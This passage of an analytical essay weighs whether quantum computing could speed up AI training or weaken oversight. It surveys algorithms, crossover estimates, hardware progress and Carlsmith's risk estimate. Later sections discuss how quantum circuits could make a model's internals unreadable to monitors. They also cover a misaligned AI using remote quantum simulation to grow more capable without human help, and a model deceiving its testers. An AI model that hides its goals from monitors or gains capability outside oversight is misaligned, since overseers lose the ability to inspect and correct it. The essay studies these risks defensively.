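Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, reach the same conclusion by comparing one ordinary graphics chip with a hypothetical quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits. The chip performs 195 trillion 16-bit multiplications a second, and the quantum computer performs about 10,000. For a quantum algorithm with a quadratic speedup to beat the chip within two weeks, each step could contain at most a fifth of one such multiplication, so it could not include even one. They list many current approaches to training among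 the applications that today's quantum algorithms will not help in the foreseeable future. They expect this to remain true even if the hardware improves by several orders of magnitude, because their assumptions strongly favour the quantum computer.

### Getting data in and out

Training a large model also requires a lot of data, which quantum computers load slowly. The imaginary machine could load about one gigabit a second, 10,000 times less than the single chip. At those rates, loading a trillion 16-bit weights would take the chip 1.6 seconds and the quantum computer about four and a half hours. Training a language model needs a lot of computing on large amounts of data, whereas Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers will suit problems that need a lot of computing on small amounts.

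Getting results out of a quantum computer is also hard. Forty qubits have about a trillion amplitudes, so they could in principle hold a trillion weights. But a measurement gives only 40 bits and destroys the state, so the computer has to rerun the whole calculation before the next one. Quantum algorithms are most useful when the answer is short, such as the factors of a number, but the result of training is the full set of weights.

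### Exponential speedups and the need for structure

For some problems, the number of steps a classical computer needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem, while the number a quantum computer needs grows far more slowly. The best-known example is Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers. It turns factoring into finding how often a certain sequence repeats, and uses interference to find that period without reading the whole sequence. Simulating molecules and materials is another example, because quantum mechanics governs them too. With an exponential speedup, even very slow quantum hardware soon overtakes ordinary chips as problems grow.

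Researchers have long suspected that exponential speedups require special structure of this kind. *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (Turturean, November 2026) proved one version of this idea. A non-public Anthropic model found the proof while working inside a research system Turturean had built, and the proof assistant Lean checked it.

The result concerns how often an algorithm reads its input. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, compares the input to a row of closed boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1. A classical read opens one box, while a quantum read can act on a superposition of many boxes without revealing everything inside them. Suppose that a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question after T reads. Turturean's theorem implies that a classical algorithm can estimate its probability of answering yes, to within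 ε, on all but a fraction δ of possible inputs. The classical algorithm needs at most

(4T)⁸ × ε⁻¹⁴ × δ⁻⁸

reads. This grows as a fixed power of T, so on most inputs the quantum algorithm cannot have an exponential advantage in reads.

The proof uses an earlier result that the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. Turturean showed that any such polynomial that varies appreciably has an influential variable, a single bit whose value noticeably affects the result. The classical algorithm reads that bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats with the most influential remaining bit until the probability hardly varies.

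The theorem is only a limited obstacle to faster training. It limits reads of the input but not total computing time. For ten quantum reads, with ε and δ both at 0.1, the bound allows about 7 × 10³⁴ classical reads, which is more than the number of bits in any real input. Very large speedups that are not exponential therefore remain possible. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions, and Blanc and colleagues point out that the equivalent statement for search problems is false. It applies to "most inputs" in the sense of most random strings of bits, and text and images are far from random.

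An exponential speedup may be possible when the data has structure that a quantum algorithm can use. *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions* (Lewis, Gilboa and McClean, 2025) gives an efficient quantum method for learning periodic neurons, whose output repeats as the input increases, and proves that the problem is hard for classical gradient-based methods. Ordinary text also has structure, but nobody has identified a hidden period in it that would help to train a language model.

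### A proposal to solve training in one go

Training consists of a very long series of small adjustments. *The Holy Grail of Quantum Artificial Intelligence* (Gabor, Sünkel and colleagues, 2020) takes its title from the goal of replacing the whole series with a quantum algorithm, and warns that the amount of training data might make this impossible. The most serious attempt so far is *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes writing many steps of gradient descent as one huge system of linear equations and solving it on an error-corrected quantum computer.

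The first is to linearise the training process. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and each training step changes it to 0.9w + 0.01w². The w² term makes this rule non-linear. Carleman linearisation treats w² as a separate unknown with its own rule. Squaring the first rule gives 0.81w² + 0.018w³ + 0.0001w⁴, so w³ and w⁴ become unknowns as well, and so on without end. If the higher powers have little effect, one can drop them and keep a finite number of linear equations.

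When a model has many weights, the unknowns include every product of two or three weights. A model with 1,000 weights has about a billion unknowns at each step if the chain stops at the third power, and about 100 billion over 100 steps. Nobody would train such a small model this way on an ordinary computer, but a quantum computer can represent 100 billion numbers as the amplitudes of 37 qubits.

The second stage is to load the starting weights into the quantum computer, which is quick only if nearly all of them are zero. The third is to solve the equations with a variant of the HHL algorithm, named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd. Its running time grows with the logarithm of the number of unknowns if each equation contains few of them and the system is not too sensitive to small errors. The fourth stage is to read out the trained weights by running the calculation many times and measuring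 the result each time.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under the right conditions, their algorithm's running time grows with the number of training steps but only with a power of the logarithm of the model's size. Going from a million weights to a trillion doubles the logarithm, whereas the computation needed for ordinary training grows a millionfold. They suggest that training classical neural networks may become a main use of quantum computers. *Towards efficient quantum algorithms for diffusion probabilistic models* (2025) applies the same linearisation to diffusion models, a type of AI that generates data such as images.

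One condition is sparsity, meaning that most weights must be zero and each weight's update must depend on few others. The other is that training must be dissipative, meaning that small errors shrink from one step to the next. Roughly, this requires the model's loss, the score that training is meant to reduce, to curve upwards in every direction, like the inside of a bowl.

Liu and colleagues used ordinary computers to check whether real networks come close to this. They took an image classifier with seven million weights, kept the largest 10 per cent and continued training. Their measure of error first fell and then grew exponentially, so they propose reading out the weights and loading them again every 100 steps. Accuracy dropped after each readout, but the drops shrank as training went on. For a network with 103 million weights, they were able to examine the curvature only once, just after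 removing 90 per cent of the weights, and it looked similarly favourable. They acknowledge that the method needs an explicit formula for each training step, which may not be available for complicated networks. They also do not claim that it would beat every possible classical method.

### Where the crossover would come

Even a favourable growth rate is not enough to calculate how large a model must be before the quantum method is faster. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, estimated this size for Liu's proposal by adding up the runtime of each stage. Their main case assumes 100 training steps and only 100 nonzero weights, regardless of model size.

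| What the comparison includes | Classical rival | Model size at crossover | Time at crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | A standard solver for the same equations | About 10³ weights | About 10⁹ seconds |
| Solver with loading and readout | The same solver | About 10⁶ weights | About 10¹⁹ seconds |
| Full training | Ordinary gradient descent | About 10²¹ weights | More than 10²⁰ seconds |

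At the first level, the quantum computer solves equations already loaded into it, and nobody reads out the answer. It overtakes the classical solver at about 1,000 weights, because the classical solver's computing time grows as the cube of the number of weights. However, a run takes 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years.

Readout greatly increases the running time, because the method needs about r³/ε² runs to read out r nonzero weights with an error of ε. With 100 nonzero weights and an error of 0.01, that is ten billion runs, which raises the total from 10⁹ seconds to 10¹⁹ seconds, more than 20 times the age of the universe.

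The third level compares the quantum method with gradient descent, since nobody trains a network by solving Liu's equations on an ordinary computer. The computation needed for gradient descent grows only in proportion to the number of weights, so the crossover moves to about 10²¹ weights, a billion times as many as in a trillion-weight model. The quantum method also loses its exponential advantage. To set up the equations, a classical computer first has to calculate the gradient, which shows how each weight affects the loss, and this computation also grows in proportion to the number of weights. Since the quantum method calculates one gradient where ordinary training calculates 100, it could never be more than about 100 times as fast over those 100 steps, even for an infinitely large model.

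Most of the assumptions behind these figures favour the quantum side:

- Each quantum gate takes 10 nanoseconds, compared with the 170 microseconds that Babbush and colleagues estimate for a Toffoli gate.
- The special quantum states needed for the most expensive gates are always ready and cost nothing to prepare.
- Training is dissipative throughout, which Wolf and colleagues call an unnatural requirement for typical networks.
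- The quantum method has to deliver only 100 weights, while ordinary training delivers all of them.
- The classical computer is a single processor that performs a billion operations a second.

The last of these matters a great deal. Meta trained one of its language models, LLaMA-65B, for 21 days on 2,048 graphics chips. At the peak speed that Hoefler and colleagues give for such a chip, these chips together perform about 400 million times as many operations a second as Wolf's processor.

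Some assumptions favour classical computers. The estimate ignores the time ordinary chips spend moving data and assumes the quantum computation runs on a single machine. It also uses an older quantum solver, because nobody has published an equally detailed cost estimate for the one Liu and colleagues had in mind. If the newer solver had similar constant factors, it would be roughly 400,000 times as fast at these settings, reducing the 10¹⁹ seconds to about 800,000 years.

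The number of nonzero weights is a more basic problem. In Liu's own tests, the network kept 10 per cent of its weights. Assuming that share, Wolf and colleagues find no crossover at any size once readout is included. The network with seven million weights would have 700,000 nonzero weights, for which the readout formula gives more than 10²¹ runs. A crossover requires the number of nonzero weights to grow more slowly than the fifth root of the model's size. For a language model with a trillion weights, the fifth root is about 250, and a model with so few nonzero weights would be useless.

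These estimates apply to one proposal, and someone may find a better one. Wolf and colleagues suggest looking for networks whose updates follow a compact rule, which would avoid calculating every gradient separately, and for ways to use the quantum result without reading it all out. AI may speed up that search, since it has already proved a central conjecture about quantum algorithms. But a new method would have to solve the problems of loading data, reading out results and calculating gradients together, and faster quantum hardware alone would not do that.

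### Saving memory instead of time

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called quantum oracle sketching, which avoids part of the loading problem by never storing the data. It takes one example at a time, uses it to make a tiny rotation in the quantum state and discards it. The rotations are designed to add up, so after enough examples the quantum computer behaves almost as if it could look up any item in the full data set. A quantum algorithm can then use that ability, and a short series of measurements turns the result into a small classical model.

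Zhao and colleagues prove that this exponentially reduces the memory needed for two common tasks, classification (such as deciding whether a film review is positive) and dimension reduction (summarising data with many features by a few numbers). For data with D features, the number of qubits needed grows as a power of the logarithm of D. Any classical machine that does as well from the same number of examples needs memory that grows almost in proportion to D. Unlike most claims of quantum advantage, this one does not rely on an unproved assumption about which problems are hard for ordinary computers.

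In simulations based on film reviews and on gene activity in single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits did the same job as classical memories 10,000 to a million times as large. This comparison counts a logical qubit and a stored number as the same size, although a logical qubit is vastly more expensive. The researchers also predicted the quantum computer's performance from their theory, since nobody can yet run such deep calculations on 60 logical qubits.

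Saving memory does not by itself make training faster, because the quantum computer still has to take in every example. Its running time therefore grows at least in proportion to the amount of data. An algorithm that makes ten times as many lookups needs 100 times as many examples. Zhao and colleagues say that a classical machine with enough memory has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice, because its gates are faster. That memory is often cheap. For a billion features, the classical machine needs to store around 800 million numbers, ignoring constant factors, which would fit in a phone's memory at four bytes each.

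The saving could still matter where data arrive too fast to store, as in particle colliders and sky surveys. The researchers prove that if the data keep changing while the pattern of interest stays the same, a classical machine with too little memory needs vastly more examples. In that case the quantum computer also saves time. They expect that a few hundred logical qubits could outperform extremely large classical memories. But AI developers already have data centres that can store their training data. The theorems also cover only linear equations and two fairly simple kinds of learning, not the training of deep networks.

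### Small quantum modules inside language models

Several groups have put quantum circuits inside existing AI models. The largest model in the 2026 trials was Qwen3-30B, an open language model with 30 billion parameters. In *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (2026) replaced eight of its 48 blocks, which held about 16 per cent of its parameters, with a module of 32 circuits of eight qubits each. The module had only 145,281 trainable parameters, yet the altered model predicted text almost as well as the original. They trained the module by simulating it on ordinary chips, then ran its circuits on a 156-qubit IBM processor while the rest of the model ran on graphics chips.

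The engineering is impressive, but the quantum part may not be what made it work, and Amoussou and colleagues claim no quantum advantage. An ordinary neural network of the same size usually did slightly better. In a few control runs, the module did better when the researchers froze its circuits at random settings or switched off the operations that entangle the qubits. Language models tend to contain redundant blocks, so many kinds of small module can replace one.

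*Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models* (Knitter, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study by the quantum computer maker IonQ and its partner QuantumBasel, reports better results. The researchers added a quantum circuit to a small language model to classify film reviews, and their best version made about 24 per cent fewer errors than the best classical one they tried. The comparison used only 250 reviews, and the researchers used the same reviews to choose some of the settings for cleaning up the hardware's output. They also estimate that beyond about 34 qubits, the quantum processor would use less energy than ordinary chips simulating the circuit, but a developer classifying film reviews would use a normal classifier, which needs no such simulation.

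A third trial, *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (Syfullah and Khalil, 2026), simulated layers of four and eight qubits in a model that answers questions about images. The best of 16 combinations of circuit and position scored 80.7 per cent, 2.28 percentage points above ordinary training of the full model. The difference is 25 of 1,097 test questions, and each version was run only once, so it could easily be luck. Replacing early parts of the model with quantum layers lowered accuracy on true-or-false questions to between 51 and 55 per cent, little better than guessing. Having fewer parameters did not reliably shorten training.

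At their present size, none of these modules could speed up training. Eight qubits have 256 amplitudes, which an ordinary chip can calculate exactly almost instantly. Ordinary chips could not simulate much larger circuits, but circuits tend to become harder to train as they grow.

### The state of the hardware

Logical qubits are improving quickly. In October 2026 the company Quantinuum announced that a logical qubit made from 73 physical ones had gone wrong in only about one in 200,000 rounds of error checking, according to Naru News. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, calls this rate a record low and says it suggests reliable machines may need far fewer qubits than people had thought. However, the logical qubit was only storing information, and calculation introduces further errors.

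Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports that a machine with 70 logical qubits, the largest recent count, completed a task that would have taken ordinary supercomputers years. Such counts are hard to compare because "logical" can mean different things. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on just 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that its code can detect errors without being able to correct them. Ivezic (2026), in *Scalable Logical Qubits*, assessed ten studies against four conditions that Microsoft and the start-up Qolab have proposed for a logical qubit to count as scalable.

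A trial by Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase is the most relevant to AI training, because it included HHL, the solver Liu's proposal relies on. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that they ran HHL and an optimisation algorithm on error-corrected logical qubits. The largest optimisation run used 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones. The researchers said they had not shown that the full calculation was fault-tolerant, meaning that errors stay under control throughout.

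The length of a calculation matters as much as the number of qubits. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that the first practical advantages will need between a million and a billion quantum operations, and broad usefulness between a billion and a trillion. If one operation in 200,000 failed, a calculation with a billion operations would have about 5,000 errors. A single run of the solver in Wolf's estimate, at 10 nanoseconds per gate for 10⁹ seconds, would use about 10¹⁷ gates, which is 100,000 times the plan's upper estimate for broad usefulness.

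### Speeding up only part of the work

Perhaps a future quantum computer will speed up one part of AI development very well, such as the search for good training settings. The effect on the whole would depend on how much of the time that part takes. If it takes a share f of the total and becomes s times as fast, Amdahl's law gives

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

To double the speed of AI training, a quantum computer would have to take over at least half of the work. If it took over a tenth and did it instantly, the other nine-tenths would take as long as before, and training would be about 11 per cent faster. Even if AI progress were exactly proportional to training speed, a doubling time of 3.6 months would fall to about 3.2 months, leaving anyone trying to build a safety test with only slightly less time.

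## Other ways quantum computing could affect alignment

Quantum computers could affect alignment even if nobody trains a large model on one. They might speed up AI progress by improving the chips or data that developers use. They might also make some AI systems harder to inspect, or give better tools to the people who inspect them.

### Better chips and better data

Simulating many interacting electrons exactly is hard for an ordinary computer, because the number of amplitudes it has to track grows exponentially with the number of particles. A quantum computer can represent the electrons with its own qubits, so researchers hope to use one to find new materials. Sevilla and Moreno ask whether these materials could lead to better ordinary chips, which would speed up AI without any change in training methods, but they leave the question open. Schiffer expects faster materials research in general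 but gives no estimate for chips.

Discovery is only the first stage in bringing a new material to market. Suppose a chip material takes three years to discover and ten more to purify, fit into a factory's process and produce in bulk. If a quantum computer cut the discovery stage to three months, the total would fall by about a fifth, from 13 years to 10.25. The hardware is not ready either. Schiffer cites an estimate that analysing a key molecule in biological nitrogen fixation would take hundreds of logical qubits, but the largest recent count is 70.

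If this route worked, it would leave less time for safety tests, but people would probably have warning because new chip factories take years to build.

Quantum computers could also produce training data. In *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) suspect that this will be quantum computing's first contribution to AI with a real-world effect. The computation required by chemists' most accurate ordinary methods grows at least as the sixth power of a molecule's size, so doubling the size requires at least 64 times as much computation. A faster method requires only eight to 16 times as much but relies on approximations. A quantum computer could calculate accurate answers for some of the difficult cases, and an ordinary AI model could learn from them to predict others with little computation.

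Some theory supports this hope. Tomašev and colleagues cite proofs that even simple classical models, given suitable training data, can solve some problems about quantum systems that are otherwise thought to be hard. But factoring probably remains hard for ordinary computers even with training data.

Such data would make AI better at chemistry and materials science. Those fields are part of the scientific research in Carlsmith's first premise, but the data would do little to improve AI's abilities in strategy or persuasion. Tomašev and colleagues expect the data to become useful in other areas eventually, but call this speculative. The cycle in their title also includes quantum hardware, because better models help engineers build better quantum computers, which produce better data. The cycle would therefore speed up quantum computing more directly than it would speed up general-purpose AI.

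### AI as a cause of quantum progress

*Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (2025), a review of how each field can help the other, reports that AI already delivers results for quantum technology, while the benefits of quantum computing for AI are still prospective.

In error correction, for example, the extra qubits in a logical qubit show which checks have failed, and a program called a decoder has to work out which errors were responsible before more build up. AlphaQubit, a neural network, learned to do this with nearly the best possible accuracy for one widely used code, up to intermediate sizes. Its successor handles larger codes and takes less than a microsecond per round.

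*Entangled Frontiers* (He, 2026), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives error rates of 0.1 to 1 per cent for two-qubit operations on the most advanced superconducting processors. Useful work in chemistry will probably require a rate of about 0.0001 per cent, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times lower.

AI can also discover quantum algorithms. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind newer forms of encryption. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company found it using unreleased Claude models. The attack concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems are so hard that cryptographers use them to protect messages against future quantum computers. Many systems use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes encryption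 more efficient. The new algorithm exploits this pattern. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored it.

The algorithm's running time depends on n, the size of each structured component. For a fixed number of components, it grows roughly as

n^(c × log n)

where c is a constant. This is much slower than exponential growth. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the figure from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹, whereas 2ⁿ would rise from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸.

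The attack needs far more operations than this simple formula suggests. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that it would take well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the current American standards. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so they do not grow in the way that would favour the attack. The group nevertheless expects improvements to the attack soon. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), a post written before he had seen the paper, Aaronson judged that the algorithm must be a significant advance in quantum algorithms generally.

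This is strong evidence that AI can invent quantum algorithms, but much weaker evidence that it will invent one for training. The lattice algorithm depends on an exact algebraic pattern, and nobody has found anything comparable in ordinary text or in a language model's weights.

The order of events matters more for alignment. The models that found the algorithm run on ordinary chips, and no existing quantum computer could run it. If quantum computers become useful largely because AI systems help design them, people will face very capable AI before quantum-assisted AI, and would have to solve much of the alignment problem before quantum computers could make it worse.

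### Why faster hardware need not change the goal

Sevilla and Moreno based their 2019 analysis on three rules of thumb about quantum computers. The speedup rule is that a quantum computer is at most exponentially faster than an ordinary one, and the speedup is usually much smaller. The obfuscation rule is that nobody can efficiently read a quantum computer's state while it runs. The isolation rule is that a quantum computer loses at least part of its superposition when it interacts with the outside world.

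Sevilla and Moreno conclude from the speedup rule that quantum computing hardly matters to the design of safe goals. An ordinary computer could do anything a quantum computer does if it had enough time, so researchers can treat a quantum computer as a very fast ordinary one. Sevilla and Moreno would not call a design safe if its goal would become dangerous once the system could calculate exponentially more.

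That is a sensible standard for an ideal design, but developers do not meet it. Some of their safeguards work only because current models have limited abilities. A sudden gain in computing power from any source could undermine those safeguards without changing the system's goal. Sevilla and Moreno also concede that quantum computing might influence which AI designs succeed, and knowing those designs in advance could help researchers make them safe.

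Sevilla and Moreno also expect quantum computing to bring alignment research more computing power but not insight. They expect the research to develop as computer chess did. Claude Shannon described the chess problem precisely in 1950, and decades of work on methods followed before a machine beat the world champion in 1997. Quantum computers help at the later stages, by solving well-defined problems faster. Alignment has no agreed mathematical definition yet, and Sevilla and Moreno knew of no case in which quantum computing had supplied one for any field. They apply the same reasoning to research on AI capabilities.

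Work on quantum algorithms could help AI even if nobody builds a quantum computer, because it sometimes leads to better classical algorithms. Tomašev and colleagues describe several supposed quantum speedups that disappeared when researchers found classical methods with comparable performance. However, these discoveries have mostly concerned fairly specialised calculations.

Sevilla and Moreno also worried that extra computing power would encourage developers to search blindly for systems that work instead of designing them from first principles, which would make AI more opaque. Developers have since moved far toward blind search using ordinary chips, and quantum computers might reinforce that trend.

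### Inspecting an AI system that uses quantum hardware

Sevilla and Moreno say monitoring may be an exception to their reassuring conclusion. Some safeguards depend on access to a system's internal state, and the obfuscation rule could make them unworkable. This seemed a minor problem in 2019 because most of the alignment research they reviewed aimed to design good goals in advance.

Developers now depend much more on checking a model after training, partly by studying its internal activity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes using interpretability to look for misalignment before release and to check whether a model's stated reasoning matches the computation that produced its answer. It also says that interpretability is very far from providing the confidence needed for a major part of a safety case. Losing access to internal activity would therefore matter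 more today than in 2019, even though the tools for studying it are still unreliable.

How much access developers would lose depends on what the quantum computer does. The least troubling case is an AI agent that runs on ordinary chips and uses a quantum computer as a tool, for example to simulate a molecule. Developers could still read the agent's internal activity, the program it submits and the result it receives. Only the intermediate state of the simulation would be unreadable, and the agent's goals would not be stored there.

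A quantum circuit inside the model would be a bigger problem, because information would pass through an unreadable step whenever the model produced an output. Small circuits are not a concern, because a developer can simulate 20 qubits on a laptop and inspect every amplitude. A circuit of 100 qubits has about 10³⁰ amplitudes, far too many to store. There is little reason to use quantum hardware for a circuit that ordinary chips can simulate easily, so the circuits that benefit from it tend to be the ones developers can't read.

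The difficulty of training quantum models may limit the problem for now. Tomašev and colleagues note that some of the quantum models that are easiest to train are also easy to simulate on ordinary computers. If this holds generally, developers will be able to inspect many of the circuits they manage to train. But researchers have found at least one class of models that a quantum computer can train efficiently and that ordinary computers probably cannot simulate.

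Developers can partly inspect even a large circuit by running it many times on the same input and measuring it at the same point each time. A full description of 40 qubits would need at least about a trillion runs, or more than 30 years at 1,000 runs a second. But developers can use randomised measurements to build a much shorter description, called a classical shadow, that captures key properties of the state. They would still have to know which properties indicate a bad goal, which is also the main difficulty with probes on ordinary models.

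Activity that nobody can read may be a reason for suspicion in an ordinary system, but it would be normal in a quantum system, so overseers could learn little from it about whether the system was misaligned.

Sevilla and Moreno reject the idea that the isolation rule would partly offset these difficulties by sealing an AI system on a quantum computer off from the world. Engineers struggle to maintain isolation because the calculations need it, but it does not contain a program. Overseers also could not reliably use a disturbed state as an alarm, because checking for the disturbance would itself disturb the state.

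*Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (2025) discusses which safety methods carry over from ordinary machine learning to quantum machine learning and which need adapting. One researcher warns that combining the two technologies in military systems could make decisions more opaque and responsibility harder to assign, but calls the military implications highly speculative. Another reports that quantum machine learning is not expected to replace ordinary machine learning. As long as the most capable models run on ordinary chips, the obfuscation rule does not explain why they are hard to understand.

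### Checking a quantum computer's answers

An overseer who cannot watch a calculation can sometimes still check its result. If a quantum computer factors a large number, for instance, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors on an ordinary computer. A simulation of a large molecule is harder to check, because an ordinary computer cannot repeat it.

In *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (2018), which Sevilla and Moreno cite, Urmila Mahadev showed that an ordinary computer can check a quantum computation by exchanging messages with the machine that performs it. The method assumes that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve learning with errors, the problem of recovering hidden numbers from equations that each contain a small error.

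Anthropic's algorithm works on certain structured versions of that problem, whereas Mahadev's method relies on the general, unstructured version. The Cryptography Incident Review Group reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that other results in the same collection strengthen the theory behind them. The November findings therefore give no reason to distrust Mahadev's method.

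Such a check can show that an untrusted quantum computer carried out the requested calculation correctly, but not that the request was a good idea or that the AI system making it has acceptable goals. A misaligned agent could request a simulation of something harmful, and the result would pass the check if it was computed correctly.

### An overseer with more computing power

Sevilla and Moreno also consider an overseer who has a quantum computer and is examining an AI system that does not. The overseer might generate part of the system's reward using random patterns that a quantum computer can produce easily but an ordinary one cannot, making the reward harder for the system to predict and exploit. This might help against a model that tries to work out what its grader wants. However, it would not make the reward measure the right thing, and it would not have helped with the CoinRun agent,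 which learned the wrong goal without any understanding of rewards.

A quantum computer could also speed up some of an overseer's checks, such as searching a huge set of possible inputs for one that makes a model do something forbidden. Grover's algorithm would need far fewer steps than trying the inputs one by one, but each step would have to run the whole model on the quantum computer. A model with a trillion weights performs about a trillion multiplications to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) if it uses every weight once. At the 10,000 multiplications a second that Hoefler and colleagues assume for a future quantum computer, a single step would take about three years. Quantum search is therefore more likely to help with small, precisely defined checks than with examining a large language model.

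In another of Sevilla and Moreno's proposals, a trusted AI system with a quantum computer would design and check a stronger successor, which would have no access to a quantum computer until it passed the check. They doubt that people could reliably enforce this restriction. It would be easier to enforce while there are few quantum computers and most users reach them through a handful of providers. The proposal also requires a first system that is already trustworthy, which people would have to build some other way.

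Sevilla and Moreno also imagine a tripwire inside the quantum computation, though they leave its design as an open question. One qubit would act as a flag, and the program would set it and freeze if the calculation reached a forbidden state. If an ordinary measurement would find the flag set about once in a million runs, an overseer would need around a million runs to notice it. A quantum technique called amplitude estimation could reduce this to on the order of a thousand. But somebody would have to define the forbidden state exactly, and nobody can yet do that for a bad goal.

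### Quantum computers and existential risk in general

Schiffer's argument is about existential risk from technology in general, not mainly AI. It starts from Toby Ord's view that human-made existential risk is already so high that humanity will probably not survive unless people reduce it. Schiffer argues that quantum simulation would accelerate technology, including dangerous technology, and that the total risk would rise if people did not also become better at governing it.

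The argument is reasonable but applies to anything that speeds up research. It also depends on whether quantum simulation helps dangerous technologies more than protective ones. Schiffer acknowledges that it could contribute to vaccines, medicines and catalysts that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It might make dangerous research on viruses easier, but it might also let scientists do some experiments without live pathogens. He doesn't estimate the balance, but he argues for giving the risks more weight than the benefits because humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe.

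One of his scenarios involves a misaligned AI system that would ordinarily need people to carry out laboratory work, and might have to pay or deceive them. With access to a quantum computer over the internet, the system could do some of that research by simulation and use the results to become more capable. This is relevant to Carlsmith's fifth premise because an AI system's dependence on people is one thing that could prevent a permanent loss of human control.

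The scenario assumes that the AI system is already misaligned, capable of original research and free to use outside computers. Such a system would already put people in serious danger, and quantum simulation would give it another tool. Someone or something would still have to manufacture whatever the system discovered. Providers can restrict access to quantum computers and keep records of what customers run on them, which is easier than monitoring every ordinary computer.

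A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could break much of the encryption that protects the internet and, presumably, stored model weights. Schiffer was less worried about this threat, which he thought was unlikely to affect existential risk much because replacements such as lattice-based encryption were available. Anthropic's algorithm somewhat weakens that reassurance, but the Cryptography Incident Review Group still recommends switching because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer operations.

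AI has also made the switch more urgent. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's existing cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

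Schiffer calls for research into quantum risks while people can still influence the technology. He recognises Collingridge's dilemma, in which people at first know too little about a technology's effects to regulate it well, but by the time they know enough, it may be too widespread to control.

### Separate rules for AI and quantum computing

Governments mostly regulate AI and quantum computing separately. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Emerging risks at the interface of artificial intelligence and quantum computing* (2026) finds that AI governance is much better developed than quantum governance. AI governance includes the European Union's AI Act and national institutes that evaluate advanced models. Governments usually deal with quantum computing through broader quantum strategies and export controls, focusing on the risks that someone will break today's encryption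 and that rivals will gain a technological lead.

The European Commission's draft Quantum Act, proposed in November 2026, makes AI-based calibration, control and error correction of quantum computers a research priority. It notes that advanced AI could threaten post-quantum encryption but, according to SIPRI, does not address the other risks of using AI to develop quantum computers. In its 2026 announcement of a webinar series on the subject, SIPRI describes governance instruments for the combined risks as mostly at an early stage. It points to security measures for research and innovation as one kind that governments can already apply.

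The gap is not yet urgent for alignment because no leading AI model depends on quantum hardware. It would become more serious if AI agents routinely used quantum computers. An institute that evaluated a model without access to a quantum computer might underestimate what the model could do with one, and a regulator that controlled exports of quantum computers might never ask which AI systems were using them. Evaluators could prepare by including quantum tools in their tests, and quantum computing providers could record when an AI agent submits a program.

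## How likely the catastrophe is, and whether to treat it as an existential threat

Whether precautions against misaligned AI are worth taking depends on how probable a catastrophe is and how high a probability would justify them. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent may think it deserves an enormous effort, while someone who puts it at 20 per cent may carry on building AI because they expect a rival to build it anyway.

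### Carlsmith's estimate

For each of his six premises, Carlsmith gave the probability that it would come true by 2070 if the earlier ones did. In 2021 he multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, such as one in which researchers deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

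The two premises he put at 40 per cent, the third (alignment is difficult) and the fifth (disempowerment), could raise the total most. If either were certain, the total would rise from 5.1 to about 13 per cent, and if both were, it would rise to 32 per cent. If it were certain that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, the total would rise only to 5.4 per cent.

Carlsmith thought safe systems might not be that hard to build, partly because training strongly against visible power-seeking could remove much of it. He also expected ordinary tests to reveal many faults unless a system deceived its testers. He saw a very large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and the disempowerment of all humanity. Damage on the smaller scale could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements.

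Carlsmith's first two premises, that capable planning systems are possible and in demand, look much more probable now that developers sell agents for long tasks. If both were certain, his other four figures would multiply to about 10 per cent, but those figures may need revising too, because the evidence since 2021 also bears on them. His figures were also rough to begin with. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

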